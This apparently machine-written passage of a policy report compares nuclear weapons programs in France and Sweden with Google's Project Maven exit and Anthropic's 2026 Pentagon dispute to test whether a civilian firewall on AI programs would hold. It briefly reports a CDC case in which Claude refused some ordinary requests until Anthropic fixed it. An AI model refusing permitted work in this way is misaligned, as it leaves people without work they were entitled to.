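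The ministers who signed these agreements knew they were paying for bomb research. Guy Mollet, who became prime minister in 1956, at first opposed a French bomb but came to support one during the year, largely under the influence of his defense minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury. Parliament knew much less. The CEA's founding ordinance required it to report each year to the head of government and the finance minister, but not to parliament, and replaced the usual financial controls on state bodies with special rules. In July 1956 Bourgès-Maunoury told deputies that France's position obliged it to have atomic weapons unless disarmament talks succeeded. But they could not debate the decree that was already funding the work, because it was secret.

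By 1957 the Bureau had a new name and was growing quickly towards a staff of about 600. In 1958 it became the CEA's Directorate of Military Applications. That April Gaillard, by then prime minister, ordered the CEA and the armed forces to be ready for a test in early 1960. De Gaulle confirmed the order in July, after returning to power. The first French bomb exploded in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 with a yield of 65 kilotons, about four times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

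Between the meeting of December 1954 and de Gaulle's confirmation, France had seven heads of government. Guillaumat ran the CEA's administration for almost all of that time, and Billaud and Journé credit the agency's unusual autonomy with keeping its policy steady. A prime minister who wanted to stop the program would also have had to master it quickly, before losing office.

### Sweden's two research programs

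Sweden's bomb research began in a military institute, the Swedish National Defence Research Institute (FOA). In August 1945, when FOA was four months old, the Supreme Commander's representative on its council asked for a report on the atomic bomb. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) traces what followed through FOA's declassified files. In 1949 FOA agreed to divide the work with AB Atomenergi, a government-controlled company that was developing civilian nuclear power. FOA would study weapons, and the company would build the reactors and a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel.

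A study that FOA finished in 1955 described a weapon of about 100 kilograms containing 6 kilograms of plutonium. Making three a year would take 600 to 700 people and an initial investment of 250 million kronor. Planners later aimed for a stock of 100 weapons, mainly for use against an invasion.

Only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed these plans until 1954, when the Supreme Commander publicly called for Swedish nuclear weapons. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who had been in favor, looked for a way to postpone the choice. In July 1958 FOA completed two research programs, one for each decision parliament might make.

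| | Device program | Protection program |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Design a Swedish bomb | Defend against an enemy's bombs |
| Plutonium | Weapons grade | Need not be weapons grade |
| Staff | 395 | 283 |
| Estimated cost | About 120 million kronor | About 100 million kronor |
| Planned result | Prototype in 1966 | Advice on tactics, equipment and fortifications |

Parliament approved the protection program that month. The government's bill ruled out research aimed directly at designing nuclear weapons unless parliament later decided otherwise. This was a condition on FOA's funding rather than a permanent legal ban. The government wanted to keep what it called freedom of action, meaning that Sweden could wait to see how disarmament talks went and still build a bomb without much delay if they failed.

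FOA therefore had to avoid designing weapons while keeping Sweden able to choose to do so. The protection program would employ about 70 percent as many people as the device program and cost more than 80 percent as much, so limiting FOA to protection research left most of the expertise in place. The two kinds of research also overlapped, because researchers who want to know what an enemy's bomb would do need to understand how it works. A Social Democratic committee concluded in December 1959 that nobody could draw a clear line between protection and design, and it recommended broader protection research.

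### Design work under another name

For the budget year 1960/61, FOA openly asked for another 5.6 million kronor to prepare for designing a bomb. The defense minister, Sven Andersson, refused because the request conflicted with the 1958 decision. The government then told FOA not to do research intended to produce "basic technical and economic information for the manufacture and testing of nuclear weapons".

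FOA had already asked AB Atomenergi in September 1959 to study how Sweden could make weapons-grade plutonium. The company delivered several reports in the spring and summer of 1960, including detailed costs and staffing for a Swedish plutonium factory. FOA also told the head of the army that a nuclear shell could be as small as 15 centimeters across, and helped the aircraft maker Saab with data for a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead.

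In 1961 a group working for the Supreme Commander, with FOA closely involved, began the most thorough study so far. The group reported in February 1962 that 100 weapons would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor and recommended acquiring the means to build them step by step.

This was mostly relabelling, which means continuing barred work in the same organisation under a permitted description. Relabelling may leave none of the traces that moving the work elsewhere would, so an overseer has to read the technical work to discover it. But overseers keep whatever access they already had, and can use it if they think to look. The same problem could arise if a civilian AI project allowed defensive military work, as Brundage suggests it perhaps should. For example, a team testing whether a model can break into a power grid has to develop much of what an attacker would need.

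The explicit ban lasted only two budget years. From 1962/63 the government left it out of FOA's instructions, although parliament had not changed its 1958 decision. FOA later produced plutonium metal in one-gram quantities and designed a miniature neutron source, the part that starts a bomb's chain reaction. It began winding down the design work in 1968, and by 1972 it had shut its plutonium laboratory and decontaminated the rooms.

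### The dispute over FOA's research

Swedes learned much of this in 1985, when the journalist Christer Larsson published a series of articles in the magazine *Ny Teknik*. He argued that a small group of ministers, officers and researchers had deceived the public, parliament and even part of the government. By his account, they had made all the preparations by 1965, and Sweden could have had a bomb within six months.

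The government asked Olof Forssberg, the Defense Department's chief legal official, to investigate. Forssberg had full access to FOA's archive, and in 1987 he rejected almost all of Larsson's interpretation. He found that parliament had banned only research aimed directly at bomb design, that it had accepted some design work as part of protection research, and that FOA had always stayed within the rules.

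Jonter agrees with Forssberg that parliament never banned every preparation for a bomb, and he thinks Larsson went too far in claiming that parliament was misled, since its defense committee was entitled to see the secret information. He also doubts that Sweden could have started production within six months, because it still had to build a plant to extract plutonium. But he concludes that FOA went beyond its limits at least a couple of times between 1958 and 1962. His best evidence is the plutonium reports of 1960, which covered production costs. Someone planning air-raid shelters needs to know how powerful a bomb is, but not how much it would cost Sweden to make the plutonium for one.

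Jonter considers two defenses that FOA could offer. The first is that it had ordered the reports for the Supreme Commander, who was not bound by the government's instructions to FOA. The second is that the ban covered research aimed at producing the information but did not cover compiling it. Jonter objects that a limit would have had little point if FOA could get around it by naming a different client or choosing its words carefully. Anders Fröman, a former FOA researcher who helped declassify the files, read Jonter's report and disagreed with his analysis of the protection research.

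They also disagree about why the ban disappeared in 1962. Forssberg thought its wording had been stricter than parliament intended. Jonter suspects that the government needed the information but did not want to ask parliament for permission while opposition to the bomb was growing, though he found no document that settles the question. Part of the dispute is about how to read a vague rule rather than about what FOA did. Jonter used firmer language in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019), where he wrote that protection research had in practice served as "a cover for continuing technical preparations".

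### What the Swedish limit achieved

The limit did more to prevent production than study. FOA used about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in total, roughly a ninth of what its 1955 study had allowed for a single bomb. Larger work needed money for plants and materials, which gave the government further chances to refuse. In 1965 military leaders wanted to start detailed planning and to stockpile uranium and the heavy water that the planned reactors needed, at a cost of 50 million kronor. FOA asked for 6 million for its part of the research. The government granted 3 million, to be spent on other defense studies. Jonter dates the practical end of the bomb plans to that refusal, in the 1966 budget, two years before Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

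The limit also postponed the choice, which gave opponents time to organise. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959. In opinion polls, support for Swedish nuclear weapons fell from 40 percent in 1957 to 17 percent in 1965, and opposition rose from 36 to 69 percent. But the delay also allowed knowledge of nuclear energy to grow. Partly for that reason, from 1963 to 1965 planners cut their estimate of the time between a decision and production from 7 years to 5.5. If relations with the Soviet Union had become much worse, protection research would have made it easier to build a bomb.

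Other causes probably mattered at least as much. The original plan depended on civilian reactors that ran on Swedish uranium and could also make plutonium for bombs. Then the United States cut the price of its enriched uranium, which buyers had to agree not to use for weapons. By the mid-1960s AB Atomenergi was developing civilian power without regard to military needs, and a bomb program would have had to pay for its own reactor. Jan Rydberg, a Swedish plutonium chemist, asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether the low price was political. Seaborg denied it, but Jonter's 2019 article describes the price cut as a deliberate attempt to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Sweden also relied on the United States for missile technology.

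The Swedish military lost some of its enthusiasm too. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear money, and the air force worried about the effect on its new fighter aircraft. Some commanders believed that the United States would protect Sweden anyway. By 1961 Erlander had concluded that nuclear weapons would make the country less safe. In *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, Jonter (2010) lists public opposition, American policy, stronger international norms and the conflict with civilian energy goals among the reasons the program ended. In 2019 he added that the outcome was hard to imagine without Erlander's skill in managing the issue.

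The comparison with France therefore cannot show that limiting weapons research prevents a country from building a bomb. France had its own uranium and reactors that could use it, and according to IRSEM, a French military research institute, American diplomacy failed to dissuade France from building one. French leaders also had more reason to doubt that allies would protect them after their defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 and the Suez crisis of 1956, when the Soviet Union threatened them with nuclear attack.

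### The four questions in each country

In France, military interest in the bomb came before the Bureau. The army's explosives service had followed the subject since 1945, and the armaments department had an atomic section from September 1951, according to Académie de l'air et de l'espace (2020). No law barred the work, so nothing could be displaced in the strict sense, and the work moved in the opposite direction, from the military to the CEA. Engineers from the atomic section joined the CEA's new weapons directorate in 1958, and their center at Limeil followed in 1959 or 1960.

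The Bureau was more secret than the rest of the CEA. A laboratory under the Defense Ministry would presumably have hidden its designs too, but would have had more trouble explaining why it needed reactors. Oversight was weak because the CEA had great autonomy and the government funded the Bureau by secret decree. If a civilian AI program's charter does not mention weapons, a government could hide military work there in the same way, whatever its leaders say publicly about peaceful aims.

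Sweden is a better test of displacement than NASA was, because FOA had been doing the barred work for 13 years when parliament imposed the limit. FOA relabelled some of that work, and some moved to AB Atomenergi and the Supreme Commander's study groups, although FOA stayed closely involved. The most dangerous part, making weapons-grade plutonium and assembling bombs, never began. The case suggests that the displacement rate can be high for paper studies and low for work that needs expensive plants.

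The protection label made the design work harder to recognise, but the limit did not make the research more secret overall, since the early plans had been secret too. Formal oversight also stayed in place, because the parliamentary defense committee kept its right to see secret information about the program. Most members of parliament did not look into the program. The government still controlled the budget, however, and its refusals in 1960 and 1966 kept the work from growing into a production program.

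## AI companies that refused military terms: Google in 2018, Anthropic in 2026

Google and Anthropic each refused to supply AI to the Pentagon on the terms it wanted. They were limiting their own sales, whereas a state that adopted a civilian firewall would be limiting its own program. A legislature could back its firewall with controls on chips and model weights, or forbid other agencies to do the barred work, and no company can do either. The two cases can show how fast a military replaces an AI supplier that refuses its terms, whether the replacement accepts looser terms, and how much outsiders can find out, but because of these differences they cannot show how much work would leave a state program.

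### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Contractors trained image-recognition software on hand-labeled footage to mark vehicles, buildings and people for an analyst to check. Google joined that year as a subcontractor. Press reports put its contract at $9 million to $15 million, a tiny sum for Google, though some of its managers hoped for much more.

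Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. The company said that the software only flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses. Many employees were unconvinced, and more than 3,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. The number of signatures later passed 4,000, about one in twenty employees, and about a dozen people resigned. The protest is firmer evidence that military work puts researchers off than Forethought's suggestion to that effect, although most staff neither signed nor resigned.

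On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He said Google would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. That October Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

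Maven continued without Google. Other contractors had worked on it from the start, and Anduril, a new defense company, joined in 2018. By 2019, Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, had taken over a large part of the work. Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had together received $50 million of Maven work after Google left. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which by then combined many kinds of intelligence to help officers find targets.

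Little is public about the terms these companies accepted. The Pentagon refused a freedom-of-information request for its records of Google's part in Maven, so even the terms that Google gave up are mostly unknown. None of the successors, including the weapons maker Anduril, is known to have asked for a ban on weapons use.

Google returned to military work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and in February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all agreed in 2025 to build military prototypes of their AI for uses including "warfighting". According to the German broadcaster DW, the Pentagon signed agreements on 1 May 2026 with seven companies, including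 Google, to run their AI on classified networks.

Google's firewall therefore lasted less than seven years, and the company removed it without needing anyone's permission. While it lasted, it kept Google's engineers off Maven but did not noticeably slow the program. This is displacement in the strict sense, because other contractors took over work that Google would otherwise have done. But the Pentagon owned the program before, during and after Google's involvement.

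### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, never tried to stay out of military work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says the company he runs was the first leading AI developer to put models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Agencies used Claude on those networks for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

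Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts Anthropic's history with defense and intelligence agencies, which had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

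Amodei called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He defended the limit on autonomous weapons with a narrower claim, that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He wrote that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work on making the models more reliable.

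The second limit was more like a manufacturer's warning about its product than a moral objection to weapons. Anthropic's firewall is therefore much narrower than Google's was, and narrower still compared with the bar on all military work in some proposals for a state program.

### The ultimatum and the ban

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two.

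| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump and Hegseth announce a ban on Anthropic; OpenAI announces its own agreement |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
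| 26 March | District court suspends the ban and one designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court leaves a second designation in force |
| 1 May | Pentagon signs classified-network agreements with seven other companies |
| 27 August | District court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | Appeals court rules for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The second threat matters for a state program because it would have removed the limits instead of moving the work elsewhere. McNamara similarly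 once told NASA that he would change the Space Act if it got in his way.

Trump announced the ban more than an hour before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that depended on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Late that night OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would deploy its models on the classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

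Negotiations with Anthropic continued after the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Amodei offered on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), to supply Claude at nominal cost during the changeover so that troops would not lose it in the middle of combat operations.

### Two courts and two laws

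Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly and requires challenges to be filed directly in the appeals court in Washington.

Judge Lin ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. But the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and its lawyers later argued instead that the company might supply a corrupted update.

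The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the opinion, says that the majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon will need new versions.

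Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to cover subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The case was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since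 2018.

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two limits were wise. Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had said the same before the ban. The Pentagon will not have to buy Claude, regardless of who wins the rehearing.

### How much work moved

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael, the official in charge of the move, as saying on 10 September that "about 90% has transitioned". He said that the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. So Claude had been running in Maven, the program that Google left in 2018, and the program had now replaced a second AI supplier.

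Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users, contracts or something else. He also had reason to make the change sound easy while the appeals court was considering whether it was lawful. Even on his figures, Claude was still doing about a tenth of the work more than six months after the ban. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer had given its offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products.

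Claude also stayed in limited use. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the district court that, under the section 3252 designation, a contractor could still use Claude under an ordinary license to write software for a national security system. The lawyers added that the Pentagon could forbid this by other means.

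The oddest exception was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and belongs to the Defense Department. In April 2026 Anthropic offered government agencies access to Mythos, a new model it was releasing for defensive cybersecurity. The district court cited news reports from that month that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, even though the second designation was in force. These reports concern a different model and a different job from the classified work Michael was counting, and they do not establish how long the NSA kept using Mythos. But they suggest that the government wanted Anthropic's best model when it had no equal substitute.

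The displacement rate counts only work that a company has barred, and Anthropic had barred only two uses, so Michael's 90 percent does not measure it. Anthropic was willing to do the intelligence analysis and planning that moved to other suppliers, and wanted to keep that work. The displacement rate for the two barred uses is unknown, because nobody has shown that the Pentagon was using Claude for either of them or that it has since used another company's model for one.

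The figure measures how much permitted work a customer will move elsewhere to avoid a limit on a small part of it. The premises of the displacement argument leave this out, but including it makes the argument stronger. If a civilian AI program offered the armed forces everything except autonomous weapons, they might reject the whole offer and build or buy a separate system. The civilian program's safety staff would then be unable to see the logistics and planning work, as well as the weapons work.

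Anthropic's refusal explains why Claude left, but some of the move to other models would have happened anyway. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had military agreements from 2025. According to a document that Biddle obtained, OpenAI and the government agreed on 6 February 2026 to expand OpenAI's contract, three weeks before Anthropic's final refusal. Michael said that relying on one company's model had been a mistake whether or not there was a dispute.

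### The successors' terms

OpenAI is the only successor whose terms are public in any detail. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes several clauses and lists three uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two nearly match the limits over which the Pentagon had expelled Anthropic the day before.

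| | Anthropic's refused terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military uses allowed | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | None without a human involved | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Technical enforcement | None by the company | Cloud-only use, with filters that OpenAI runs |

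OpenAI's surveillance terms eventually covered much of what Anthropic had asked for. The first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After a public backlash, the company and the Pentagon agreed on 2 March to add a ban on deliberately tracking Americans. The ban included tracking with personal data bought from companies, the gap Amodei had pointed out. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that nobody had yet formally signed the new language. Words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental.

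The contract's limits on weapons are weaker. It prohibits only what law or Pentagon policy already prohibits, and current policy requires senior review of autonomous weapons but does not ban them. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The company relies mainly on a technical argument. Its models run in data centers, not on weapons, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is probably true of a drone that must work when its radio link is jammed, but a model in a data center could still choose targets for weapons that stay connected.

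OpenAI claims that its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. This is plausible in one respect. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full control of the software that screens requests, can update it, and will have staff with security clearances working alongside the users. But this control is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. If a supplier's power to change how its model behaves is a security risk, then a company that runs live filters on a military system poses more of that risk than one with no access.

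Outsiders cannot check most of this. The Intercept (2026) noted in March that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the contract. A freedom-of-information lawsuit later produced a heavily redacted version in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", one that seldom declines a request. OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. According to Biddle, a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. None of the documents released in the lawsuit is marked as a draft.

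A customer can have an innocent reason to want few refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A military planner would have similar trouble with a model that refused any request mentioning explosives. But refusals are also one way a supplier can enforce a limit without watching each user. The Pentagon asked for the phrase, and if it survived into the contract, OpenAI's technical safeguards are weaker than the company says.

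Even less is known about the other companies. One said its contract requires human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. The lawsuit has led to the release of four companies' 2025 prototype contracts, including Google's, but in September The Intercept (2026) was still waiting for the classified-network contracts of every company except OpenAI. Google's terms are therefore as little known as those of the companies that replaced it on Maven.

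### Whether Anthropic was an overseer

Anthropic was never an overseer in the sense used here, because it could not read the Pentagon's requests to Claude or switch off a deployed model. The military version included software that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores. A user who violated the two limits would have broken a contract, but Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a news report.

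Anthropic could ask how the military used Claude, and it seems to have done so once. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company suggested that the episode had been a misunderstanding. The Pentagon still listed the question among its reasons for treating Anthropic as a threat, which could discourage other suppliers from asking similar questions.

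The formal overseers kept their powers. Congress, the inspector general and the Pentagon's weapons testers, whose office Hegseth had cut in 2025, could examine OpenAI's models as easily as they could examine Claude. The Pentagon and its cloud providers had tested each version of Claude before use without Anthropic's supervision.

OpenAI may see more than Anthropic did. It says its system will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. But it has a commercial interest in keeping the contract, and its cleared staff could not tell the public what they saw. In the illustrative model, the chance of catching a fault might have risen slightly if OpenAI's account is right, or fallen slightly if suppliers have stopped asking questions. There is no good evidence for a large change either way.

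Anthropic's refusal made some information public. Most of what is publicly known about the terms for Claude on classified networks comes from Anthropic's lawsuits, which a supplier that accepted every term would have had no reason to file. OpenAI published parts of its own contract because people asked how it had obtained terms that Anthropic could not.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that a company should not decide how an elected government fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the case more carefully, arguing that officials answerable to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Reuters' *US appeals court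 upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail.

As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it is a serious problem, because a commander with minutes to respond to an attack should not have to wait for an executive to answer the phone. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions, and observed that Michael was describing an offer to relax a limit.

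Amodei agreed that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, but replied that the two limits covered broad kinds of use and that Anthropic had never tried to control particular operations. The Pentagon could also buy elsewhere, and he offered to help it do so. Critics of the ban mostly attacked the punishment. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group, argues that the appeal ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure how it affects them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their own companies stood to get the work.

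The Pentagon's principle is sound up to a point, but "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to existing law. Congress wrote most surveillance law before anyone could analyse purchased data on everybody at once. It has not voted on whether the Pentagon may do that with AI, so in practice the choice fell to Hegseth and his lawyers. A company's contract is a poor substitute for legislation, since the next company can agree to different terms, but the problem Amodei described was the lack of legislation.

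This objection has much less force against a state program. If Congress put a civilian firewall around a national AI project, elected officials would be setting the limit, so the Pentagon could not complain that a private company was overruling them. It could still argue that the limit was unwise, or look for another supplier.

### The four questions for both companies

In both cases, the military work began before the dispute. Maven was already running when Google joined it, and defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude for well over a year when the Pentagon demanded new terms. Anthropic's two limits were as old as its military contracts, so the change in terms came from the Pentagon.

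Other contractors took over Google's share of Maven, and there is no sign that any important part of it lapsed. Most of Anthropic's permitted work moved elsewhere within about six months. Competition did much to speed the move, since at least three other companies had comparable models and Pentagon agreements. A state program with a monopoly on frontier AI would have no such competitors.

The work did not become more secret after the companies refused. Claude was on classified networks, as are its replacements. Maven's contracts were hard to see both while Google held one and afterwards. Public knowledge of military AI contracts grew in 2026 because of the lawsuits.

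Formal oversight stayed the same in both cases because the Pentagon owned the work throughout, but some informal oversight was lost. Google's employees had learned what their company was doing and forced it to stop, but they could do this only at Google. Workers at Palantir or Anduril had joined companies that routinely sell to the military, and were less likely to object.

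## Federal AI programs in 2025 and 2026, and what differs about AI

The United States has no state AGI program, but it already has two large federal AI efforts. The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, a research program that includes nuclear weapons work, and the Pentagon runs a military effort that relies on models from private companies. A future civilian firewall would have to accommodate both. It would also apply to a technology that is far easier to copy than a satellite or a bomb.

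### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He told the Energy Department to build a single secure platform combining the department's supercomputers with the government's scientific data. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and run AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as planning and analysing experiments.

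Trump created the mission by order, without a new law from Congress, using existing powers and available funds, so a later president could end it with another order. The energy secretary must report on it each year to the president, but Trump did not require a report to Congress. Congress can still refuse to fund it.

Trump put no limit on weapons work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories, joined the Genesis Mission within a week. It asked AI developers, cloud companies and universities how to develop AI on classified systems. Its announcement, *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission* (2025), listed "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" as part of the agency's job.

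The weapons side also produced the platform's "first tangible demonstration", according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Announces Aires Tide, a National Security Innovation Developed Using AI* (2026). The demonstration was Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that the weapons laboratories designed with AI and supercomputers. In May 2026 the laboratories dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an Army range in Utah. The agency says developing it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional methods, though these are its own figures for one proof of concept.

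Scientific American noted that most public descriptions of the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission emphasize science, while seven of its first 26 research challenges concerned nuclear weapons and national security. More than 15 agencies contributed to a longer list of 33 challenges, nine of which come under protecting the nation from threats. In one, the Energy Department and the Pentagon will use AI to design parts and "full systems" for conventional and nuclear weapons, and hope to cut design time from years to months. Another includes new ways to purify plutonium. Some of the nine are more defensive, such as detecting biological threats early.

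Civilian and weapons researchers share much of the equipment. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* describes a platform that pools data, models and agents from both sides. The weapons laboratories do civilian research too. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reports that the two laboratories lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, and puts the whole mission at $5 billion.

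The Genesis Mission therefore resembles the Atomic Energy Commission more than NASA, and it may show whether weapons work still brings secrecy into the science around it. The early signs are mixed. Trump ordered strict vetting of outside users. But the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 projects, 168 of them led by universities, and the department launched an open-models initiative that August.

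The mission may already have lost a partner because of a dispute over military terms. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among the first signatories. A longer list the department published in 2026 includes the other three but not Anthropic, likely because Trump ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products. A civilian firewall would not have prevented this, because the order covered civilian agencies too.

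Genesis is not an attempt to build AGI. Its researchers get general-purpose models from industry partners, although the NNSA has said it wants to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". The budget is also small by the industry's standards. Brandon Williams, the NNSA's head, called all US government spending on AI "a rounding error" beside the industry's, as GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster* reported. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the industry's spending and computing power.)

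### The Pentagon's AI office

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". As a result, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which supplies AI across the armed forces and runs Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not reflect any technical advance.

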